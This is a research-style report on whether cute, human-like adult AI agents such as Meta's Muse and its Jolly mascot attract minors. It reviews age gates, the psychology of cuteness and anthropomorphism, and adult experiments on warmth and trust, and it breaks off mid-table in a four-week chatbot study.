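# Cute and human-like AI products for adults, and whether they draw in children

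## The products and what it would mean for them to draw in children

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent for people aged 18 and over. The agent soon had a mascot, Jolly, a fuzzy cartoon creature with rosy cheeks, and in December Meta began selling a $299 keychain gadget with Jolly on its screen. Child-safety campaigners object that a product that looks like a toy will attract children, whatever minimum age its terms set. The argument for the design is that a friendly character makes adults more willing to trust an unfamiliar technology, while the age limit keeps children out.

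The dispute involves other products besides Muse. Anthropomorphic design means giving a product human or animal-like features, such as a face, a name, a voice, a personality or apparent feelings, and technology companies have used it for decades. Newer products combine a character with a system that can hold a conversation, and their rules bar anyone under 18. Drawing in children means causing them to try, or keep using, a product they would otherwise have left alone. In this report, a minor is anyone under 18, a child is under 13 and an adolescent is 13 to 17, except where a study or a law sets other limits. The worry about drawing in children extends to adolescents.

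### Muse, Jolly and the Muse Charm

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent can act on the user's behalf. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, lists sending emails, booking travel, filling in forms and negotiating. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. It remembers details the user mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted. Meta compares talking to Muse with messaging another person, and people can do so in WhatsApp or in Muse's own app. Users can name the agent, create an avatar for it and set how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta expects the free tier to be enough for most people, and also sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse launched in the United States and reached Britain in November, according to Hutchinson's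 *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (2026).

Jolly arrived after the agent did. Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, describes a mascot that users can customise and the publicity campaign for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted Jolly memes on X, and Spotify and GitHub drew their own versions to announce that their services worked with Muse. Dellinger (2026), in *Don’t Believe His Lies*, likened Jolly to a Labubu, a collectible monster doll that many adults buy. *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* (The A.V. Club, 2026) covers the sexual memes that Meta employees used to promote Jolly. Those memes suggest that the campaign was aimed at adults, but they also put a cuddly figure in front of anybody who scrolls through X, so they are weak evidence either way.

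The gadget, the Muse Charm, has a touchscreen about two inches across that mainly displays the mascot, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). A button on the side wakes the agent. The Charm also has two cameras, microphones, a fingerprint sensor and its own mobile connection, which is free for the first year. It can take notes in meetings and make purchases once the user approves them. Meta advertises it with the line "Your agent, shaped by you" and invites buyers to choose its name, look and voice. American customers could order one from December 1, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) announced its general sale, including in Meta's own shops, on December 3.

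Pero (2026), in *More Meta Muse Hardware Could Be in the Pipeline*, likened the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet on a keychain that became a craze among schoolchildren in the 1990s. *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in October Meta released Waddle World, an app that offers children "Tamagotchi-style" pet raising. Within six weeks, the company offered children a virtual pet and adults something that reminded a reviewer of one. The overlap is awkward for Meta, but it is limited to looks, because Muse runs errands and its owner has nothing to feed or raise.

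### The age limit and the objections to the design

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* that Muse's terms require users to be at least 18, or older where local rules set a higher age. This limit is important because Muse will write sexual material for a user who asks. After a reporter for WIRED magazine got it to do so in October, Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said that adults could choose such conversations for themselves and that the company did not block lawful adult behaviour. This position is coherent if all of Muse's users are adults, so it depends on how well the age gate, the check that admits or refuses users by age, keeps children out.

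It is hard to establish what age check, if any, Muse uses. Methods of establishing a user's age, known as age assurance, range from asking for a birthday, to estimating or predicting age from data, to verifying it against a record, and they differ greatly in strength. In its launch statement, Meta described Muse's safeguards at length, including Sentinel, a separate system that must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, but did not describe an age check or mention the age limit.

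Meta has disclosed more about a related product, its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities in its apps. In an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Meta announced a pause in teenagers' access to these characters. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction technology. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant. Meta therefore has tools beyond a tick-box and has used them to keep minors from chatbots with personalities. The announcement concerned only AI characters, so it doesn't show whether Meta uses the same tools for Muse.

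The Charm itself does little to keep children out. Setting it up requires a phone with the Muse app, so buyers face whatever age check the app applies. The fingerprint sensor can match a finger to an owner but can't verify the owner's age. The $299 price is a better barrier, since few children have that much to spend, but it doesn't keep them from using the app, which is free.

No public figures on minors' use of Muse appear to exist as of early December 2026. At the Charm's launch, Meta claimed that "Millions of people already use Muse" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Muse Charm launches in the US*) but gave no breakdown by age. Even a breakdown from account records would not settle how many minors use Muse, because a 14-year-old who has entered a false birthday counts as an adult in those records until another check detects it.

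Campaigners have objected regardless, and they were making their argument before Muse existed. When Disney agreed in December 2025 to let people make videos of its characters on OpenAI's video platform, Sora, the American nonprofit Fairplay attacked the deal in *Disney Betrays Kids with OpenAI Deal, Child Advocacy Group Says* (2025). Its director, Josh Golin, noted that OpenAI barred children from Sora and accused the company of "luring young kids to their platform using some of their favorite characters". On September 30, 2026, Fairplay issued another statement, about the mascots that Meta and OpenAI had given their agents. The two cases differ because Mickey Mouse was already popular with children when he came to Sora, whereas Jolly had no audience of any age before September. Any appeal Jolly has to children must therefore come from how it looks and behaves, and from Meta's publicity.

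A second objection concerns what happens to a minor who gains access. In TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, AI experts and campaigners warned of severe risks to children and teenagers, and the article emphasized the combination of a disarming look with always-on microphones and ambient recording. It came out in November, before the Charm was on sale, and TechSpot describes the finished device as waking at the press of a button. Still, the device can record meetings, and Meta has not said how long it keeps the audio. A plain grey box with the same microphones would raise the same privacy worry, so cuteness matters here only if it leads more children to use the device or makes them talk to it more freely.

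Meta has said little in reply about the mascot, and did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design. Its designers have talked about adults. In Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, who came to Meta from Apple, explain that they wanted the Charm to earn the trust of people wary of Meta. A Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites also found wariness, with 72% of respondents saying they would not share their card details with a shopping agent. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that people may infer from a cute and friendly character that the agent behind it is safe and easy to use. Experiments would be needed to show whether they do, but adults have no better grounds than children for inferring safety from a face.

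### Dots, Mico, Siri and some necessary distinctions

OpenAI unveiled its own agents, Dots, on September 29, 2026, with colourful characters that wear berets, bow ties or glasses. The characters are optional. OpenAI told Sataua that its designers wanted something approachable that would not get in the way of work. It also said that distinct names and looks help people tell several agents apart in a shared workspace, and that animation shows when an agent is busy. These reasons are practical and have nothing to do with children, though they explain the different colours better than the accessories.

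Microsoft had made a similar move a year earlier. Since October 2025, its AI assistant, Copilot, has offered an optional face for voice mode called Mico, an animated blob that changes colour and expression during a conversation. Apple's Siri has a name and a voice, but the company has long shown it on screen as a waveform or a glow, with no eyes or body. Joseph, in conversation with Sataua, nonetheless grouped Siri with Amazon's Alexa and with Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, as friendly faces on software. That grouping is fair in a loose sense, but it combines features that may affect children quite differently.

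A mascot is a character that represents a product, whether or not users can talk to it. A persona is the consistent character and manner in which an AI system talks. Siri has a persona but no mascot. The Jolly in GitHub's announcement was only a mascot, while the Jolly that answers a Muse user also has a persona, and the user can alter both. A companion device is a physical object with an AI persona, such as the Charm. These features can appear in any combination, so anyone who complains about "cute AI" needs to specify which one they think attracts children. People can see a mascot in an advertisement or app store before they use the product, but they encounter the persona only when they use it.

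A persona can have a relational style, a way of talking in which the AI expresses care, feelings or commitment to the user. An AI companion is a system that people design or use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Meta presents Muse as a tool for getting things done, so it is not a companion by design, but Meta permits sexual conversations, and some users could easily use it as a companion. Surveys define companions differently, which affects their counts. For the mascot's looks, the relevant term is baby schema, the set of infant-like features, such as large eyes, a round face and a big head, that people tend to find cute.

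### Four claims in one

"Cute design draws in children" packs together four claims, and any of them can hold while another fails.

One meaning of drawing in children is that they like the design. This is the easiest to believe and to test, since a researcher can show children two pictures and ask which they prefer. But a child can adore Jolly as a sticker without ever opening the app, and adults may like the same features just as much. Adults may also like them less. Fear (2026), in *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, found the character irritating. If many adults shared that reaction, a mascot could make a product's audience younger by putting adults off.

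Drawing in children could also mean that minors get access, which depends on the age gate and hardly at all on the design. Minors can get past a weak gate even if the product has no character, while an appealing mascot can't harm those whom a strong gate keeps out. Evidence that minors are using an adults-only product is therefore evidence about its age gate.

The causal claim is that minors use the product because of its design, not because it is useful or famous. The critics' case against the design depends on this claim, which is the hardest to establish.

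The last is that minors who gain access keep using the product or become attached to it. A teenager might open Muse every evening because it is good at homework, without being attached to it. Its memory and unprompted suggestions would give users of any age reasons to return. Signs of attachment would include distress at losing the agent or a preference for its company over that of friends. The persona and its relational style are probably the main causes of attachment, with the mascot contributing less, so a company could remove the cartoon without solving the problem.

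It is hard to establish whether a cute design draws in children, because user counts cannot show why they came. If a leak from Meta revealed half a million minors on Muse, it would prove that minors had access, but not how many would have come for the same agent with a plain icon. Muse is useful and free, which is reason enough for a teenager to want it, and it is also famous. *The Problem with the Ultimate Trust Meta’s Adorable AI Demands* (Bailo and Nicholls, 2026) traces its rise to the top of the app charts to the moment when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, showed it off at a conference in late September. Dellinger, writing that same week, reported that it had already been near the top of the App Store for weeks, since the agent was announced. If so, Muse became popular before most of the attention to its mascot, Jolly. Chart positions do not separate minors from adults, so neither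 account shows what brought in minors, but both give a reason for Muse's success that does not involve its mascot's looks.

Testing the causal claim requires a comparison with a plainer version of the same product. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign some people to see Muse with Jolly and others to see Muse with an abstract symbol, keeping the abilities, price, publicity and manner of speech the same. With random assignment, any reliable difference in uptake would be due to the mascot. If the claim is that the design appeals selectively to children, meaning that it raises their interest more than adults', the test would have to include both minors and adults. Each comparison should change only one feature. If the version without Jolly also spoke more drily, nobody could tell whether the mascot or the manner of speech had made the difference. To separate the two effects, a researcher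 would need four versions, one for each combination of mascot or no mascot and warm or plain manner.

Nobody can properly run this test on an adults-only product, because it would mean giving the product to minors. Researchers can measure whether minors want a product from its picture or description, but that is closer to measuring liking than use. Naturally occurring comparisons are poor substitutes. OpenAI could compare Dots users who chose a character with those who did not, but the two groups differ in other ways, possibly including age. Comparing Muse with Siri would be worse, because the two differ in nearly every way. Meta could compare sign-ups before and after Jolly appeared, but the mascot and Zuckerberg got their main publicity at the same time, so their effects would be hard to separate.

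### An invented example

People could still dispute what the result of a perfect experiment meant. In an invented example, a company offers an agent to 1,000 adults and 1,000 minors, and the age gate stops nobody. When the agent is plain, 10% of the adults and 4% of the minors take it up. When the same agent has a mascot, 15% of the adults and 8% of the minors do.

| | Plain version | With mascot | Gain in percentage points | Proportional change |
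|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) | 5 | 1.5 times |
| Minors who use it | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) | 4 | 2 times |
| Minors' share of all users | about 29% | about 35% | about 6 | about 1.2 times |

The company can correctly say that the mascot attracted more adults than minors (50 against 40, or five percentage points against four). Its critics can correctly reply that use doubled among minors and rose by only half among adults, so the product's audience has become younger. The mascot therefore appeals selectively to minors if the measure is proportional change or minors' share of users, but not if it is percentage points.

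With the adult figures fixed, the two measures conflict only when minors' uptake with the mascot is between 6% and 9%. Minors' proportional gain exceeds adults' once their uptake passes 6%, but their gain in percentage points doesn't exceed adults' until it passes 9%. Below 6% both measures favour the company, and above 9% both favour its critics. The figure of 8% falls between the two thresholds, and real results may well do so too, because an adults-only product normally starts with few minors, and a small starting figure doubles easily.

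Minors' share of users rises whenever their use grows by a larger proportion than adults' use, however many of each there are. But the size of the share depends heavily on the ratio of adults to minors in the population. If there are three adults to every minor, which is closer to the ratio in a rich country, the same percentages give a rise from about 12% to about 15%. A report that "15% of users are minors" and one that "35% of users are minors" could therefore describe the same mascot with the same effect.

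The example also separates the number of minors who use the product from the number the mascot drew in. With the mascot, 80 minors use the product, but 40 of them would have used it anyway. A headline about 80 minors on a cute adults-only agent would make the mascot's effect look twice as large as it was, and no one could know that without comparing the plain version.

Which measure to use depends on the concern. Proportional change and minors' share of users are better for judging whether a design suits minors more than adults. If the concern is harm, the relevant measure is the number of additional minors, regardless of how many adults are added. If the mascot had raised minors' uptake only from 4% to 5%, adults would have gained more on every measure and minors' share of users would have fallen to 25%, but ten more minors in every thousand would still be using a product that its maker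 considers unfit for them.

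## Why cute and human-like design works on people, and how children may differ

Psychologists have studied two effects that could make a mascot or an agent appealing. People find some shapes cute, and they treat some objects as if they had minds. A product can have only one of these effects, such as a fluffy keychain that is cute or a voice like Siri's that suggests a mind. The effects have separate explanations and may change differently with age.

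### Baby schema

In 1943, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz described baby schema, the features that make people find something cute: a large head, a domed forehead, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, chubby cheeks and a soft, elastic surface. He later added clumsy movement. Lorenz thought these features trigger an instinct to look after whatever has them. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) notes that most later researchers have studied only the face. The original list suits mascots better, because designers can also choose a character's body, texture and movements.

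Lorenz thought that something could look cute without being young. His well-known drawing compares a child with a man, but its other pairs are all adult animals, such as a Pekinese and a hound. A character or a machine can therefore have baby schema without depicting a baby. *Isn't It Cute* reports an experiment in which 57 people looked at pictures of car fronts, some of which the researchers had made more babyish, for instance by enlarging the headlights. Participants responded more warmly to the babyish cars, as measured by their ratings and facial muscle activity, and the effect had not faded when they saw the pictures again. Cars are products for adults, so babyish features can make an adult product more appealing to adults.

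*Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) tested Lorenz's idea by altering photographs of 17 babies. Earlier tests had used simple drawings, or photographs of different babies who also differed in hair and eye colour. The study made two versions of each face, a more babyish one with a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and a less babyish one with the opposite changes, all within the normal range for infants. Sixty-two students rated how cute the faces were, and another 44 rated how much they wanted to take care of each baby. The babyish versions scored higher on both. Women and men gave similar cuteness ratings, but only women wanted to care for the babyish versions more than for the unaltered photographs. Finding something cute is therefore partly separate from wanting to care for it.

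Cute faces also attract attention. In one experiment that Kawaguchi and Waller describe, adults saw a baby's face beside an adult's, then responded faster to a target on the baby's side, at least in the right half of their field of vision. To measure how drawn people are to a face, researchers have let them control how long its picture stays on the screen. Women in particular tend to keep babies' faces there longer than adults' faces. The evidence from brain imaging is mixed. Glocker and colleagues found that babyish faces activated the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, but another group found no such effect in two studies of mothers.

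Attention, care and approach could all help a product, since people have to notice an app before they can install it. But these experiments measured reactions to pictures over a few seconds, not whether people would sign up for an agent and use it every day. Checking a mascot against Lorenz's list also can't predict its effect. Eye size alone is only weakly related to how cute people find a face, and Kawaguchi and Waller point out that the features work in combination. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, which extends the concept to names and AI avatars, treats cuteness as a response in the viewer rather than a property of the object. The same mascot may therefore seem cuter to one age group than to another.

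### Who finds babyish features cute

If the response to cuteness exists to make people look after infants, adults should have it most strongly, because they provide most of the care. But children provide some too. *Children aged 7–9 prefer cuteness in baby faces* (Saxton, Pollet and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of societies around the world in which children were the most likely carers, apart from the mother, in 46 of the 138 societies with usable records. The evolutionary argument therefore gives a reason to expect children to find babies cute, but no reason to expect them to do so more than adults.

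*Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) compared children and adults directly. The researchers altered photographs of people, dogs and cats as Glocker and colleagues had altered photographs of babies. Fifty British children aged 3 to 6 saw both versions of each face side by side, and eye-tracking showed that they looked longer at the babyish one. The difference came mainly from the adult faces, and the researchers could not rule out that baby-faced adults held the children's attention because they were novel. Another 32 children and 58 students rated the faces for cuteness on a five-point scale. Averaged over all the kinds of face, the babyish versions scored about 0.2 points higher than the others among both children and students, so in this small sample baby schema did not appeal more to young children than to adults.

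Slightly older children may be less sensitive than adults to differences in cuteness. Saxton and colleagues showed pairs of nearly identical baby faces to 65 children aged 7 to 9 and to 330 adults, and asked which was cuter. The children picked the face that the researchers had made cuter less often than the adults did, and in one of the two sets of pictures they did not pick it reliably. The differences were subtle, though. A cartoon mascot has exaggerated features, so a child who misses a slightly larger forehead in a photograph could still respond to the mascot.

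Experiments with teddy bears also suggest that the preference for babyish features grows during childhood. In *The survival of the cutest* (1995), Morris, Reddy and Bunting let children choose among eight bears, half with babyish features and half with adult ones. Four-year-olds preferred the adult-looking bears by 17 choices to 7, according to East Carolina University's *Teddy Bears*, while children aged 6 to 8 were over three times as likely to choose a babyish one. Eight bears are too few for a firm conclusion, and Saxton and colleagues note that the bears differed in more than their babyish features.

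A much larger study found that other features may matter more to children. *The science of cuteness* (Blanc, Tribot and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements of 436 teddy bears from 11,188 French people aged 3 to 92. Participants saw two bears at a time and chose the more beautiful, the more comforting or the one they would rather protect. Long fur had the largest effect on cuteness at every age. *What teddy bears reveal about comfort and care* (Dolan, 2025) reports that adults were more sensitive than children to features such as large eyes and small muzzles, although adults disliked very large eyes. Children preferred rounder chests and bright colours such as green, pink and blue, while adults favoured classic brown bears. Participants volunteered, and many were attached to a stuffed toy of their own. Based on the published data, the researchers' models also appear to have compared children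 under 10 with people over 60, so the contrast with 30-year-olds could be smaller. If the pattern holds for mascots, a pink or green character would be more likely than a brown one with big eyes to appeal to children in particular.

Evidence on adolescents is scarce and contradictory. Saxton and colleagues mention one study in which girls aged 12 and 13 who had begun to menstruate preferred pictures of babies more strongly than girls who had not. In another, girls' interest in interacting with babies declined between the ages of 10 and 15. Both studies concerned real babies and neither included boys, so they are of little use for predicting how a 15-year-old would respond to Jolly.

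### Toy-like products and their buyers

The teddy-bear research also suggests that a toy's appearance doesn't always show who it is meant for. Adults buy most teddy bears for young children, yet the youngest children in the experiment by Morris and colleagues mostly did not choose the babyish ones. Many bears may therefore look babyish more because adults like that look than because children do. Anne-Sophie Tribot, a researcher on the French study, suggests in the University of Montpellier's *What Your Teddy Bear Reveals About You and Your Relationship with Nature* that adults associate bears with comfort, and that this will decide which one they buy for a child.

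Other toy-like products are not specifically for children. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) describes several that companies sell for comfort or as fashion accessories. Casio's Moflin is a robot pet that reportedly becomes more expressive the more its owner strokes it. Sharp's Poketomo is a palm-sized talking robot modelled on a meerkat, and Mirumi, from the startup Yukai Engineering, clips onto a bag and turns its head at a sound or touch. In the United States, a company led by a former head of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot plans to sell a furry robot called a Familiar. The company's co-founder told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that the robot is for the general public, and older people are one likely group of buyers.

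People could easily mistake pictures of these robots for toys, and the robots may appeal to children too. A Tokyo hospital has used Moflin to keep child patients company since February 2026, so the same robot can suit both a lonely adult and a child in hospital. The Straits Times also cites a forecast that the global market will reach $7.37 billion in 2032, more than double its 2025 level, but gives no breakdown by age. Sales figures like these are evidence of demand for cute robots, but they don't measure how much of it comes from adults. A toy-like look is therefore weak evidence that a company wants children as customers, and its advertising, shops and prices are better evidence.

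### Treating machines as social beings

Muse and Dots are cute, and they also talk. People often attribute human intentions and feelings to nonhuman things, which is called anthropomorphism. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people do this.

One factor is people's extensive knowledge of other people, which they use to understand other things when something brings it to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Another factor is the wish to predict and understand what is going on. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, 2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably, but when it lurches or stalls, the driver may feel that it has a mind of its own. The last factor is the wish for company, which should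 make people with too little human contact more inclined to find company in objects.

The wish for company has the weakest evidence of the three. An early study by Epley and others found that lonelier people humanised gadgets more, but Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues repeated it with 885 Americans and found little or no such link (*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, 2024). Other researchers instead found that feeling connected to others made people humanise robots more, according to PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023), although the participants only imagined the robots from pictures, descriptions or a short video. Xiao and colleagues' results do fit the wish to predict, since people humanised gadgets more when they felt less able to control them.

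An agent would encourage anthropomorphism even without a mascot. It uses language, which brings humans to mind, and it acts while its user is away, sometimes in ways the user did not expect. A mascot adds eyes and a body. We can't tell from the theory how much each cue contributes, or whether a face makes much difference to an agent that already talks. The theory does give some reason to expect a stronger effect on young children, because they know a lot about people and almost nothing about software, though many adults don't know how a language model works either.

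Knowing that a computer is a machine may do little to stop people from treating it like a person. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even experienced computer users judged computers by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Nass and his team later found that people were polite to a computer that asked them for an evaluation. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people also applied gender stereotypes to computers, and concluded that they did so mindlessly. On this account, an adult who thanks an agent does so out of habit and need not believe that the agent is a person.

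Repeated contact can lead to a parasocial bond, a one-sided relationship with a character or performer. Sociologists introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how audiences felt about people on television and radio. Advertising mascots and television cartoons can also create this kind of bond. An AI agent answers and remembers, so the exchange goes both ways even if the affection is one-sided. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, observes that many teenagers know an AI system is not a person and still feel that it is like someone. Nass's findings suggest that much the same can be true of adults.

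### What children make of talking machines

Gelman and colleagues, in *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects*, presented evidence that even 3-year-olds understand much of the difference between living and non-living things. So if children are more susceptible to cute and human-like design, it may not be because they think the character is alive. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, believed that young children are animists who attribute life to things like the sun and the wind, but Gelman and colleagues objected that he had asked about things young children don't know well.

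Robots are harder to classify because they look or behave like living things. In *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things*, Saylor, Somanader and colleagues (2011) asked 3- and 4-year-olds whether humanoid robots, a girl and a camera had various properties of living things and machines. The 4-year-olds tended to treat the robots as inanimate, while the 3-year-olds' answers varied more. Today's agents are far more fluent than those robots, so testing children with them might give a different result. Children may also talk about a robot as if it were alive without believing that it is. In *Behaving as or behaving as if*, Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether children who treat a robot as alive are pretending, as they might with a doll, or have begun to see such robots as a new category between the living and the non-living.

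By primary school, then, confusion about what is alive is unlikely to be the main explanation. If most 4-year-olds can tell that a robot is a machine, a 10-year-old who likes talking to Jolly probably does so knowing it is a machine. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) questions the common practice of treating anthropomorphism as natural in children but looking for special circumstances to explain it in adults. If Airenti is right, children and adults differ less in this respect than Piaget's theory would suggest.

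Adolescents have little trouble telling machines from living things, but they may be more sensitive to how a machine treats them. According to Neugnot-Cerioli's review, approval and standing among peers become especially important in adolescence, and sensitivity to rewards develops sooner than self-control. Teenagers can reason well in calm conditions and still take more risks when social feedback or an immediate reward is involved. An agent that is always available and rarely disagrees provides plenty of social feedback and immediate reward. This argument concerns the agent's persona and how it relates to users, not the mascot's looks. It also rests partly on consultations with experts and companies, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that direct evidence about teenagers and AI is uneven.

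### Two rival predictions

These theories support two predictions about a cute mascot on an adults-only agent. One is that the mascot raises interest most among young children and less with each later age group. Children's taste for bright colours and their limited knowledge of software favour this prediction. The other is that cuteness works about equally well on children and adults, but less well on adolescents. Borgi and colleagues obtained similar ratings from young children and students, which favours the claim about children and adults. The weaker effect on adolescents is more speculative. Teenagers who care about their standing among peers may avoid anything that makes them look childish. If so, they should avoid a cute keychain gadget more than a cute app, because other people can see the gadget.

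The dip would matter a great deal in practice because teenagers are the minors most able to get access. They have phones and can type in a false birthday. If they find Jolly babyish, the mascot might put them off even while younger children love it. Preschoolers are the best-studied group, but they are the least likely to set up an agent on their own.

A test that treated everyone under 18 as one group could miss differences between children and adolescents. If a mascot raised uptake by four percentage points among children and lowered it by four among adolescents, the average effect across equal numbers of each would be zero. The company could then report that its mascot had no effect on minors.

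## Experiments on adults

The best-known study of cute AI agents, *The role of cuteness on consumer attachment to artificial intelligence agents* (Yim, Cui and Walsh, 2023), is a survey rather than an experiment. Yim, Cui and Walsh asked users of such agents about two kinds of cuteness, baby schema (infant-like features) and whimsical cuteness (playfulness). Users who found their agent cute in either way tended to be more attached to it and to trust it more, particularly to believe that it meant well. More attached users also reported being more satisfied, using the agent more often and being more willing to buy what it recommended.

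Yim and colleagues, writing in the January 2024 issue of the Journal of Research in Interactive Marketing, relied on what people reported about themselves and did not observe anyone using an agent or buying anything. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which checks whether a set of correlations fits a proposed chain of causes. They proposed that cuteness leads to trust and trust leads to attachment, but the same correlations could fit a chain that runs the other way, since people who have grown fond of an agent may come to find it cute. The survey is good evidence that cuteness, trust and attachment go together among adult users, but weak evidence that giving an agent a cute face would produce trust and attachment.

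### The effect of a picture

Most experiments on cute pictures don't involve AI. *Three Essays on the Impact of Cuteness on Consumer Behavior* (Yim, 2021) reports four experiments in which seeing cute images made people more willing to take risks, apparently by making them less conscientious. The effect reversed when people were in a caring frame of mind. If the increase in risk-taking carries over to software, a mascot might make adults quicker to hand over their card details even if they didn't trust the agent any more than before.

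In the same dissertation, however, Yim used data from an online property marketplace and a further experiment, and found that salespeople with babyish faces attracted less engagement than those with mature faces when customers were highly involved in the decision. People are surely highly involved when deciding whether to let an agent read their email and spend their money, so a babyish mascot could put careful adults off.

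*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the effect of a chatbot's picture from that of its manner of speaking. The researchers recruited 1,256 adults, over 90% of them American, for a single session with a chatbot that recommended investments. They tested all eight combinations of picture (a photograph of a man or an image of a computer), name (David or a code number) and manner (friendly with small talk, or dry and procedural).

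A friendly manner raised human-likeness ratings the most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and the name added 0.01. None of the three had a reliable effect on trust.

Participants who thought the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, and Reani and colleagues infer that human-like design builds trust indirectly. But people who are inclined to trust a chatbot may also be inclined to call it human-like, which could also explain the link. Even if the link is entirely causal, the friendly manner would have raised trust by only roughly 0.1 points out of seven, based on the published correlations.

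The photograph showed a man, so this experiment tested whether a picture makes a chatbot seem human, not whether it makes the chatbot seem cute. Few studies appear to have added a cute character to an otherwise identical agent and recorded how much people use it. The evidence on how adults respond to mascots like Jolly therefore still comes mostly from research on other things, such as babies' faces, car fronts and teddy bears.

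### A warm manner in short conversations

Researchers have done much more work on how an AI system talks, partly because they can change its manner with a few lines of instructions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 adults each complete 18 interactions with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 in one sitting. In about half of these interactions, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, and trust by 0.6 points. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no reliable effect on human-likeness.

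Competence seems to matter about four times as much as warmth for trust, but the ratio depends on the levels of each that Kadambi and colleagues tested. Their least competent chatbot was deliberately poor, and no company would sell it. Most of the benefit of warmth came between the lowest and middle levels, so making an already pleasant agent more affectionate might add very little trust.

For the other half of the participants, the chatbot varied in empathy. Expressing understanding of the user's feelings raised trust by about half a point. Appearing to share those feelings made the chatbot seem more human-like but did not affect trust. An agent can therefore gain trust by seeming attentive, without claiming to have feelings of its own.

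The results above are all ratings. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) also measured behaviour, among 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person had a short conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For some people, the chatbot had a human emoji, a name, an informal tone and uneven response times. For others, it had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent delivery. Separately, the researchers made it either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task. The human-like presentation and the warm style together raised ratings of its human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and each alone raised them by about 0.2.

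Participants then played a game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, with a payment that depended on the result. They entrusted practically the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. People wrote more to the human-like chatbot, by 0.25 standard deviations, but it also wrote more to them, so they may have been matching the length of its messages.

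This experiment can't isolate the effect of a picture either, since the emoji came with an informal tone and irregular timing. It does weaken the claim that friendly design makes adults trust a product more. Companies hope for that trust, and critics fear there will be too much of it. In the two large experiments that measured trust, in finance and in everyday chat, people did not reliably trust the more human-like versions more. Both experiments were brief, though, and people may come to trust an agent for other reasons after weeks of use.

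### Four weeks of a relational style

Attachment takes time to develop, so the longest experiments are the most useful. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to a text chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot had no face or voice, so any effects came from its words.

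The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They could adjust its strength in steps from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's ordinary manner) to +1. At positive settings, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived through things and showed a personal interest in the user. Instructing a chatbot to be warm can produce similar behaviour, but users can often change that behaviour through conversation, whereas the steering vector keeps it stable.

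The table gives the average difference between people who had one of the two warm versions and people who had one of the two cold ones.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
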